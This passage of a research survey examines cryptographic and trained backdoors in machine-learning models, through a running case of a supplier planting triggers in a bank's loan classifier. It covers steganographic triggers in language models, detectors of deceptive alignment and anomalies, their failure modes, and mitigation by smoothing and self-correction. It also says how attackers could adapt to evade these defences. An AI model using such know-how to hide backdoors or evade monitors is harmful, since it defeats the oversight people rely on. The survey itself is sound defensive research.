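Despite the gap in the proof, the obfuscation might still hide the stored string from a bank that knows s*, in which case reading the activations would achieve nothing. Neither paper settles whether it does, but the bank doesn't need to look inside the model.

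### Scrambling the low-order bits

Theorem 12 assumes that the trained network is L-Lipschitz, meaning that if two inputs differ by at most r in every coordinate, the network's outputs differ by at most L·r. The bank can use this assumption to run a test that isn't in the paper but follows from the paper's definitions.

Suppose each coordinate of the input lies between 0 and 1, L is 1,000, and Snoogle uses only the bits after the twentieth. The bank takes an incoming application, replaces those bits with random bits and runs the model again. Each coordinate moves by less than one millionth, so the clean network's output can change by at most about 0.001, plus a small rounding error from the conversions.

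Suppose instead that the application contains a trigger. The clean network would score the applicant at 0.2, a refusal, but the backdoor raises the score to 0.9. The random bits wipe out the seed and the signature, so the score falls back to about 0.2. If the bank flags every application whose score moves by more than 0.01, it will almost never flag an honest one, and it will miss only triggers that barely changed the score.

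This resembles the bit-flip test for the signature backdoor, except that the theorem here assumes the original classifier is stable, while in the signature case the bank had to hope it was. Snoogle also can't protect the trigger with an error-correcting code, because the bank replaces every bit that could hold the code.

The bank may not know L or which bits Snoogle used. It can measure how far the score normally moves by scrambling the bits of archived applications, starting with the last bit the model reads and working upwards. Snoogle could respond by using higher-order bits, so that the bank has to make larger changes and the scores of honest applications move more. But Snoogle's own changes to the application would then be larger too.

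The sudden jump at a trigger also points to a slip in the published proof. The proof applies the Lipschitz bound to the backdoored circuit to show that the backdoor survives the conversion from circuit to network, but the backdoored circuit violates that bound at every trigger. The backdoor probably survives anyway, because the conversion takes a median over slightly shifted copies of the input, and nearly all the copies of each of Snoogle's triggers round to the same bits. Undetectability doesn't depend on this part of the proof.

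So this backdoor is white-box undetectable in any obfuscated network, but a bank that can only query the model can recognise its useful triggers. The clean classifier is smooth, meaning it gives nearly the same answer on neighbouring inputs, so the bank can query a neighbour to learn what the answer should have been. This doesn't work against the attack on circuits, because the clean function there is pseudorandom and its values on neighbouring inputs reveal nothing about the right answer.

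### Language models

Text has no low-order bits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues hide the seed in the wording of the prompt. They assume a steganographic function that can hide a secret code in a text and read it out again. When the hidden code matches, the model behaves like a second, malicious model concealed inside it. Theorem 29 shows that the backdoored model is white-box undetectable when compared with the honest obfuscated model, but the distinguisher is again not given a trigger.

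Their illustration encodes each bit by whether a word has a typo. A 128-bit seed would need 128 words, with about half of them misspelled, which any reader would notice. A practical attacker would need a subtler method, and they leave its design to others.

This version has no signature, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable backdoors for language models to future work. A defender who can read the hidden code could therefore copy it from a suspicious prompt into several harmless ones. The same test exposes triggers in Ngo and colleagues' image classifier.

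A defender who can't read the code could correct the spelling in a prompt or reword it, then compare the replies to the two versions. This is the text counterpart of scrambling the low-order bits, but it comes without a guarantee because no Lipschitz bound applies to text. A model without a backdoor may also answer a reworded question differently.

### Honest models that contain obfuscated circuits

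Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honestly generated models in this construction must contain obfuscated Boolean circuits. They consider such models more contrived than their own, and they consider the construction far from practical.

The objection is strong because white-box undetectability is always relative to an honest training procedure. The theorem does not cover a bank that asks for the network as it came out of training, with no obfuscation. If Snoogle delivered an obfuscated circuit anyway, the bank would have good reason to refuse it. The attack on circuits has the same weakness, since its clean program is also obfuscated.

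Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have honest reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting a design from competitors or keeping people from extracting private training data from the weights. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source.

Those reasons are legitimate, but a bank that accepts them gives up much of what it hoped to gain from having the weights. Suppliers today would also have to use heuristic obfuscation rather than iO. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020), the cryptographer Amit Sahai calls practical obfuscators "ludicrously broken", typically within hours of release. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether heuristic methods, or any cryptographic tool weaker than iO, could hide a backdoor as well.

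### Obfuscation assumptions in December 2026

Both theorems assume that iO exists, which many cryptographers doubted for years. Researchers proposed candidates from 2013 onwards, but others kept breaking them. In 2020, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, by Jain, Lin and Sahai, gave the first construction from widely studied assumptions. It relies on four of them, each in a "subexponential" form, which requires the problem to resist even attacks that take somewhat longer than polynomial time.

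One of the four assumptions concerns pairings, an operation available on certain elliptic curves. A quantum computer could break this assumption, as Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge, so the construction is at best secure against ordinary computers.

Elliptic curves came under suspicion in December 2026. In an advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Valsorda infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

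Google and Mozilla then began to drop P-256, one of those curves. The details remain secret. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* quotes a cryptographer who sees no sign that the browser makers believe a practical attack on the curve exists.

None of these sources discusses iO, so it is hard to say what this means for it. P-256 isn't one of the curves used for pairings. A faster attack on 256-bit keys could also leave the assumption intact, because the assumption concerns how the difficulty grows with key size. A polynomial-time method for elliptic curves in general would break the assumption, which the security proof of Jain, Lin and Sahai depends on. The backdoor theorems would still hold, since they assume only that some obfuscator exists, but nobody would have an obfuscator based on well-studied assumptions.

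The alternatives use lattices. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, call the existence of post-quantum iO the main open question in the field. They write that all the lattice candidates rest on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

More recent candidates remain, and *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists one that combines NTRU, an older problem about structured lattices, with a new assumption called Equivocal LWE.

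Anthropic's November 2026 algorithm also targets structured lattices, though it isn't clear that it affects this candidate. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the weakest settings of the current encryption standards. Anthropic still has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, according to its statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026).

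Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) extend iO from circuits to programs that accept inputs of any length, using a new variant of the puncturing technique. They also show that a weaker form of iO, whose failure researchers could check efficiently, is enough. Ordinary iO lacks this property because confirming that two circuits agree on every input can take exponential time.

The other ingredients rest on safer assumptions, since they need only one-way functions. Snoogle could sign its triggers with ML-DSA, the standardised version of Dilithium, which Valsorda considers sound.

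## What activation-based detectors have caught in trained models

In theory, obfuscation can hide a trigger from every efficient detector, but nobody can yet build such a backdoor. Researchers have tested run-time detectors on models that learned their hidden behaviour through ordinary training. Detection ranged from near-perfect to no better than chance, and these results apply only partly to cryptographic backdoors.

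### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts with the example of an AI system that predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) The system might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so checking the output can't distinguish them.

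ARC plans to find an explanation for the model's predictions on trusted cases, where nobody tampers with anything, and then check whether the same explanation accounts for its prediction in a new case. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, this method is meant to flag inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs look normal.

ARC hopes the same method will catch a deceptively aligned model. Such a model's honest answers in training and its false answers after deployment may involve the same parts of the model, but different mechanisms should produce them. A deceptive model does no harm until it acts on its deception, and by then the defender has the input that triggered it. If the detector flags that input, the operators can shut the model down and retrain it. ARC concedes this may be inadequate if a shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or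 if nobody can supervise the model properly on the flagged cases.

ARC suggested backdoors as a test case, and expected that recognising an attack as it happens would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest". By the time of its 2024 post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC had proved that an efficient defender can fail even when given the trigger, so it concluded only that detecting a backdoor when its trigger arrives may be possible in practice.

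The method could also raise false alarms. If the trusted cases include no robberies, the detector may flag a clever new way of stopping a thief just as it would a tampered camera. In the bank example, it could likewise flag an honest customer in unusual circumstances.

ARC has not yet found a satisfactory definition of an explanation. Other researchers are building detectors, and harder tests for them, without such a definition. Erik, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, describes this work as a complement to ARC's theory.

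### Mahalanobis distance

The basic detector records a network's activations on trusted inputs and fits a Gaussian to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then scores a new input with activations z by its Mahalanobis distance,

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

This measures how many standard deviations z is from the mean, accounting for correlations between activations. The detector flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

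Suppose a layer has two units. On trusted inputs, each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

d² = (z₁² − 1.8z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.19.

An input with activations (2, 2) has a distance of 2.05, which about 12% of trusted inputs would exceed. An input with activations (1, −1) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, and neither value is unusual alone. But the units have moved in opposite directions, so its distance by this measure is 4.47, which only about one trusted input in 22,000 would exceed.

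Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. Detectors usually compute a distance at each of several layers and combine the results.

### Quirky language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this detector and many others. They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. In one version of the addition task, the faulty rule is to add one to the first digit of every sum, so Bob's answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

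The detectors trained only on Alice prompts and had to pick out Bob prompts. Since a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name, Johnston and colleagues replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the other 12 Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names, and came from the hardest quarter.

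The detectors combined different features with different scores. Besides raw activations, the features included:

- estimates of how much each attention head (a component that moves information between words) affected the answer
- the outputs of sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features that are mostly inactive.

The scores included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a new point with the density around nearby trusted points.

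Johnston and colleagues report each result as an AUROC, the probability that a random Bob prompt gets a higher score than a random Alice prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The best detectors that scored each prompt as it arrived reached 0.85 and 0.76. A detector that had access to the whole unlabelled test set before scoring reached 0.94 and 0.79.

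An AUROC of 0.82 is well above chance but would not be much use to the bank. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow Gaussians with the same spread, a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs catches only about 15% of anomalous ones.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average over all detectors and the best single result for each of four tasks where both models had learned to treat the names differently.

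| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic in both models. On the other tasks, the detectors' averages for Llama were all close to chance or below it. Llama had never learned Bob's rule on some of those tasks, so the detectors had nothing to find, but this doesn't explain the failures on populations and sentiment. The population task was also severely flawed, because the right answer was almost always "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones, but the detectors still worked in Mistral despite this shift.

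Trying a different activation-based detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those from counting autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted prompts. The detectors based on attention heads were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simple combinations of the two kinds did not improve performance.

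The detectors' success depended mostly on whether the model already separated the two modes in its activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Ordinary training often produces this separation but doesn't guarantee it.

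Most detectors did slightly better when Alice and Bob gave the same answer than when they disagreed. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.83 when they agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. This is encouraging for ARC's idea, because an output check can't tell two identical answers apart. But the detectors may have responded to the model's representation of the kind of name in its input, rather than to the faulty rule itself.

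EleutherAI, where Johnston and Belrose work, had earlier averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on the two-name version of these tasks. It later tried Mahalanobis distance on adversarial images, which are closer to the triggers in the cryptographic constructions. The AUROC was around 0.8 for a standard image classifier, but no better than chance for one designed to resist such images.

### Functional attribution

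A newer method works with the weights instead of the activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted inputs can account for the model's behaviour on a new one. Their detector works in three steps:

1. It makes many small random changes to the weights, staying close to the original model and favouring changes that keep its errors on trusted data low.
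2. After each change, it records the model's loss (a measure of error) on every trusted input and on the new one. The right answer for the new input is unknown, so the detector measures the loss against the original model's own answer.
3. It computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, then averages the results. A low average is suspicious.

For example, a model may use the same wing-detecting weights to classify two ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, so its losses on them rise and fall together. If a backdoored model classifies a picture as an aeroplane because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner, its loss on that picture depends on other weights and does not rise and fall with the others.

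Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely on weight changes that barely affect performance on trusted data, because ordinary testing would otherwise expose it. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. On clean images, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. They predict that detection will succeed when a certain ratio exceeds 1. The measured ratio was 1.15, a narrow margin even in this small network.

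On image classifiers, the method did better than existing defences. Keenan and colleagues tested it against seven kinds of attack on four datasets, using backdoored models from the public collection BackdoorBench. They scored each defence by how much it reduced the attack's success, minus any loss of accuracy on clean images. A score of 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best detector for inputs arriving one at a time averaged 0.93. The best existing defence, STRIP, which mixes other images into the input and checks how much the prediction varies, averaged 0.83.

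These figures somewhat overstate how well all the run-time detectors would work in practice, because Keenan and colleagues set each threshold at the value that gave the best score. A bank would have to choose its threshold without knowing which inputs were triggers. The advantage also shrank when attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, with averages of 0.63 and 0.59.

The gap was larger for language models. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to give a hostile reply whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. In a harder version, the trigger was any biography in the prompt that described a software engineer, with no fixed trigger word. The table shows the AUROCs.

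| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Researchers can also train a model so that activation-based detectors miss its hidden behaviour. On one such model, Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.66, while functional attribution scored 1.00. But nobody had trained that model to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who expected it.

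Functional attribution also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on an addition task. That test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' test because it used the original two names, kept the difficulty constant and let the detector compare all the test prompts with one another.

The method needs few trusted inputs. On one image classifier, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. But it is slow because it runs the model again after every change to the weights. Each Gemma prompt took about 12 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a faster detector first and running theirs only on the suspicious ones.

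### From trained backdoors to cryptographic ones

No published study appears to have run an activation-based detector on the triggers of a cryptographic backdoor. Collins et al., Choudhary et al. and Eggen et al. did not try this.

A detector's success on trained backdoors is weak evidence that it would catch cryptographic ones. As Bogdanov and colleagues note, most other work on backdoors is empirical and offers no proof of undetectability. When a model learns a backdoor from examples, training rewards it for giving the attacker's output and usually does nothing to make the activations look normal. A detector that relies on abnormal activations may not work on a backdoor whose designer has proved that it is hard to find. Failure on trained backdoors doesn't show that a detector would fail on cryptographic ones either, since a detector that misses Bob's view of film reviews might still detect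 a signature check.

The theory implies that neither Mahalanobis distance nor functional attribution can do noticeably better than guessing on the obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues, because both are efficient algorithms.

The other constructions have no such theorem, but we can make rough predictions from their published definitions. In the signature backdoor, the unit that carries the accept bit is always 0 on trusted inputs and becomes 1 on a trigger. A Gaussian fitted to the trusted activations has almost no variance for that unit, so the trigger's Mahalanobis distance should be very large.

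The same score should also catch triggers in the random ReLU network, even after Snoogle shrinks them to normal length. In the earlier example with 1,000 units, if we treat the units as independent for simplicity, the squared distance is about 1,000 ± 66 for ordinary inputs and 1,850 for the trigger. The bank would not need to know that Snoogle had hidden a direction in the weights. The score would probably miss the photo-matching backdoor, because its triggers leave the activations almost unchanged.

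### A general score and the sign flip

A general-purpose score can miss a pattern that a tailored test finds easily. In Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor for random Fourier features, the trigger reverses the sign of every feature. If the trusted activations average zero, a vector and its negative have the same Mahalanobis distance. In the two-unit example, (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both have a distance of 2.05.

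In practice, the average features aren't exactly zero, which leaves a faint signal. Suppose the network has 1,200 features and the average kernel value between two ordinary applications is 0.01, as in the earlier example. If the detector again treats features as independent, the squared distance is about 1,200 ± 25 for ordinary applications and 1,248 for a typical trigger. The gap is at most about two standard deviations, so a threshold that caught half the triggers would also wrongly flag two or three of every hundred ordinary applications.

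The consistency test works much better on the same activations, as long as the bank contains a close reference. If the average kernel value fell to 0.001, the rise in squared distance would shrink to about 5 and become too small to distinguish from the noise, but the consistency test would still give −0.64 in the earlier example.

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations of any kind, so the random variation in 1,200 features masks the reversal, while the consistency test checks only for the reversal. A detector that modelled the correlations between features might do better than this simplified Mahalanobis test.

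Functional attribution could fail here for a different reason if the defender changes only the output weights. The trigger reverses every feature, which flips both the sign of the weighted sum and the model's decision. The detector measures loss against that decision, so the two reversals cancel. However the output weights change, the loss on the trigger is almost exactly the loss on the original application, so the detector gives both inputs the same score.

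This backdoor works through the same features and output weights as all ordinary predictions, which undermines the assumption that a hidden mechanism relies on weights that those predictions hardly use.

Changing the hidden weights as well might expose the trigger, because it would disturb the weights' half-integer inner products with the key. The key in the example has length 6.3, so it would magnify the changes, and the loss on the trigger would vary in ways that the loss on the original would not. But an honest application equally far from the archive would also magnify them, so the bank might flag both. Collins and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could run this experiment on a network with 1,200 features.

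## Neutralising a triggered input without detecting it

A bank that can't tell whether an application contains a trigger may still be able to make the trigger harmless. It would run every application through a procedure that returns a sound decision whether or not someone used Snoogle's key to alter the application. Choudhary and colleagues call for more research on such methods because they consider detection fundamentally limited against backdoors with cryptographic proofs.

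Training the delivered model a little further does not reliably remove a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some configurations but not in others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it can fail completely. By adding one layer, Snoogle can rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. They leave open whether the random Fourier features and ReLU backdoors can also survive further training. The defences below keep the model as delivered and change how the bank uses it on each input.

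### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing. The bank adds random noise to the application x many times, runs the model h on each noisy copy, and averages the answers:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + t), where each coordinate of t comes from N(0, σ²).

The answers must lie between −1 and 1, as loan decisions do. The bank can only estimate this average, but with 2,000 copies the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value with probability above 99.9%, however many coordinates the application has.

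Theorem 7.1 gives two bounds. In the second, f* is the true function the model is supposed to learn, and a model's error is its average absolute difference from f*.

- For any inputs x and y, |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.
- The error of h̃ is at most the error of h plus 2Lσ√d.

The first bound limits how much a trigger can change the smoothed answer. It holds without assumptions about f* or how Snoogle built h. The printed proof omits a term, but the bound is correct, and a direct calculation reduces the constant from e√2 (about 3.84) to √(2/π) (about 0.80).

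The second bound, on the loss of accuracy, does need assumptions about f*. Moving the input by one unit must change f* by at most L, and ordinary inputs must be spread evenly over some region. The proof also sets f* to 0 outside that region, so f* has to fade to 0 at the edge. If the bank doubts these assumptions, it can still smooth the model and measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its archive.

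The two bounds pull in opposite directions. More noise protects against larger triggers, but it also blurs the differences between honest customers.

### The paper's parameter example

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a model whose error is at most ε and a true function with L ≤ d^(−3/4). With σ = εd^(1/4), the added error 2Lσ√d is at most 2ε, so the total error is at most 3ε. Two inputs get smoothed answers within 1/4 of each other if they are at most εd^(1/4)/(4√2e) apart. For binary inputs, they conclude that changing the answer substantially requires flipping a number of bits at least proportional to √d.

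With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, σ is 1 and the total error is at most 0.3. The protected distance is only 0.065, while flipping one bit from 0 to 1 moves the input by 1. So the guarantee doesn't cover even one flip unless the input has at least about 560 million bits, or about a million with the better constant.

The example also assumes that the true function f* barely varies. Two strings of 10,000 bits are at most 100 apart in Euclidean distance, and L is 0.001, so f* can change by at most 0.1 between them, while an approval and a refusal differ by 2. Counting bit flips would suit binary data better, and Goldwasser and colleagues say a similar theorem holds for noise that flips bits at random.

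That kind of noise should work well against the plain signature backdoor. If the bank flips each bit with probability 1%, a 512-bit signature stays intact in only about 0.6% of the copies, so the average depends almost entirely on the original model. The bank loses little if that model tolerates a few flipped bits.

### Smoothing the Fourier-feature trigger

The trigger for random Fourier features has a much larger effect on the smoothed answer. Its key has length 2√k, where k is the number of nonzero coordinates. Under the first bound, σ must be at least about 31√k, or 6.4√k with the better constant, to bring the smoothed answers for x and x' within 1/4 of each other.

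In the network of Collins and colleagues, which has 64 input coordinates and k = 10, σ would have to be about 97, or 20 with the better constant. Even with σ = 20, the second bound allows an added error of 320L. Keeping that error below 0.1 would require L to be at most about 0.0003, so a clearly approved input and a clearly refused one would have to be at least 6,400 apart, about a thousand times the length of the key.

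The network itself loses its signal at a much lower noise level. Averaging over the noise multiplies each cosine feature by exp(−2π²σ²‖gᵢ‖²), where gᵢ is the feature's weight vector. With 64 coordinates, a typical feature shrinks to about a twentieth of its size at σ = 0.05 and to nothing measurable at σ = 20.

There is a more basic problem, which follows from the construction although the paper doesn't discuss it. The key reverses the decision at practically every point, including the noisy copies. So for every noise vector t,

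h(x' + t) = −h(x + t), and therefore h̃(x') = −h̃(x).

Smoothing does not restore the original decision at any σ. It brings the two answers together only by pushing both towards zero, where the bank learns nothing about the customer. Collins and colleagues list smoothing among the experiments they did not run, and by this calculation it would fail on their network.

### How Snoogle can respond

Even where smoothing works, the bank must know roughly how large the triggers are. If Snoogle learns σ, it can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, or protect a signature with an error-correcting code. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that neutralising a backdoor might take so much noise that the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs. They advise caution and say the method doesn't give absolute immunity.

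*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out that Snoogle can also corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs. To get one favoured customer approved, it could make the model approve every application close to theirs. The noisy copies would then all get the same wrong answer. The first bound would still hold, because it guarantees only that nearby inputs get similar answers, not that the answers are right. Inputs from such a neighbourhood can be so rare in the ordinary data that the model's measured accuracy doesn't change.

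### Asking about other inputs instead

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids this weakness by querying the model at random ordinary inputs, which may be far from the suspicious one. Snoogle can't corrupt the model's answers on many of these inputs without making it visibly inaccurate. The bank then uses those answers and a known regularity in the true function to work out the answer for the suspicious input.

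The technique, called self-correction, comes from 1980s work on unreliable programs. Suppose a program should multiply its input by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. It gives the correct answer for 96 of the 101 possible inputs, but Snoogle has made it return 90 instead of 39 for the input 20.

To get the answer for 20 without submitting 20, the bank picks a random number, say 63, and asks the program for the answers at 63 and at 20 − 63, which is −43, or 58 after adding 101. The program returns 37 and 2. Because the true function is linear, these add up to the answer for 20, which is 39.

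Each of the two queries is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, even though the queries are related, so the chance that at least one gets a wrong answer is below 10%. If the bank repeats the procedure 21 times and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls below one in 500,000, and the bank never learns whether 20 was a trigger.

### Linear functions on a bounded region

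This doesn't directly apply to loan applications, because real quantities don't wrap around. If a field ranges from 0 to 100, the second query would be −43, which is outside that range, and the model may never have been accurate there. Even when the second query stays within range, its distribution depends on the suspicious input, so Snoogle could choose a trigger that steers that query towards corrupted points.

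The bank picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input x*, so that each point, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the region. Two values determine a linear function along a line, so the bank can use the answers at these points to extrapolate the value at x*. For example, if a linear function of one variable is 23 at 40 and 48 at 90, it must be 13 at 20. The bank repeats this with new lines and takes the median of the extrapolated values.

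However, this method amplifies small errors. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its edge, so the two points tend to be close together and far from x*. Suppose x* is at the centre of a ball of radius 1 in 64 dimensions, and the points lie on the same side at distances 0.97 and 0.99 from it. An error of 0.01 in each answer can then become an error of 0.98 at x*.

In general, the error grows in proportion to the number of coordinates n. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs, which is about 0.00008 for 64 coordinates and δ = 0.1. Snoogle can still choose where the answer falls within the margin of δ, which might be enough to decide a borderline application.

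If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, the bank can use some labelled data to remove any systematic bias. This also reduces the growth of the error from n to about n^0.9, a modest improvement at 64 coordinates.

### Local and global mitigation

The linear method is a local mitigator, which takes one input and returns one cleaned answer, whereas a global mitigator returns an entire clean model. Both need only query access to Snoogle's model, and both must use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could just discard Snoogle's.

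The security definition requires the mitigator's output to be essentially the same whichever sufficiently accurate model Snoogle delivered. For each data distribution, the output must closely match an ideal distribution of clean models that doesn't depend on Snoogle's choice. The paper gives mitigators for three classes of true function, assuming in each case that ordinary inputs are evenly distributed.

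| True function is close to | Type | What the bank needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Local | A number of queries that doesn't depend on n, and no labelled data in the basic version | Errors grow by a factor of about n |
| A polynomial of degree r | Local | A number of queries proportional to r, and no labelled data | Errors grow by up to about (nr²)^r |
| A Fourier-heavy function of n bits | Global | Queries and labelled data | The model must already be very accurate |

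The polynomial method queries r + 1 points on each line instead of two. With 64 coordinates and r = 2, the growth factor is already about 65,000, ignoring constants.

A function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is too small. The bank uses the standard Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the parities with large weights by querying Snoogle's model. It then estimates the weights from its own labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same parities, so Snoogle can't influence the result through its choice of model.

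Decision trees of depth log n belong to this class. The best known method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, while mitigation takes polynomial time. Snoogle's model saves the bank work even if it contains a backdoor, because the bank can query it on any inputs it chooses. But mitigation requires that the model be wrong on at most a fraction of order 1/n² of inputs.

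### What the bank has to assume

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* lets the attacker choose the suspicious input, whereas Christiano and colleagues draw the trigger at random in their game. But it assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the data distribution and that the true function belongs to one of the three classes. The paper also shows that secure mitigation can't work for every distribution.

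The guarantee holds only if the true function is close to linear, which the bank generally can't check as easily as it can check the accuracy of Snoogle's model on fresh labelled applications. A bank that needs random Fourier features probably has data that a linear function doesn't fit, so this defence may not help where smoothing fails.

The local guarantee also covers only inputs inside the region. A triggered input that the key has moved far outside the region would need a separate check. Even inside the region, the bank gets the right answer for the application it received, which may differ from the right answer for the original. If Snoogle has changed the income field substantially, even a perfect classifier might approve the loan.

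### Guarantees from later work

A later paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), supports using computation on each input. It proves that a defender who computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof uses an artificial task and several cryptographic assumptions.

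In the task, each question contains a certified stage of a long computation that nobody can speed up, and a valid answer is a certified later stage. An attacker can keep feeding a fixed model its own answers as new questions until it fails. Encryption hides how far the computation has gone, so the model can't detect which question it will fail on. Once a question arrives, a defender can carry out the next steps on the encrypted data, which takes roughly √S steps if training took S.

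The theorem assumes that the model's maker is honest, so it doesn't give the bank a way to clean Snoogle's model. Gluch and colleagues also cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues of practical defences that act when the input arrives. None of these defences withstood adaptive attackers better than fixed defences did, and all of them increased the computation needed to run the model.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several generative models instead of cleaning one. Its algorithm either produces an output or abstains, and its risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group. The user doesn't need to know which models are safest.

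Taking the median of several models' probabilities can limit the effect of a trigger that works on only one of them. Suppose a trigger makes Snoogle's model give a harmful reply with probability 90%, while two other models each give it with probability 0.1%. Picking a model at random would produce the reply about 30% of the time, but the median probability is 0.1%. The actual algorithm is more efficient than computing medians over all possible replies, and it makes the best possible trade-off between worst-case risk and abstaining.

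The algorithm will often abstain unless the safe models give reasonable probability to some of the same outputs. The algorithm also needs each model's output probabilities, which a supplier might not disclose.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method with Reliable Consensus Sampling, which tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts to produce an output and identifies models that are unsafe for a particular task. It comes with a proof that the user can control the risk threshold. According to the paper, consensus sampling requires more safe models than unsafe ones. A bank using three language models could therefore tolerate one from Snoogle, but not a second from a supplier working with Snoogle.
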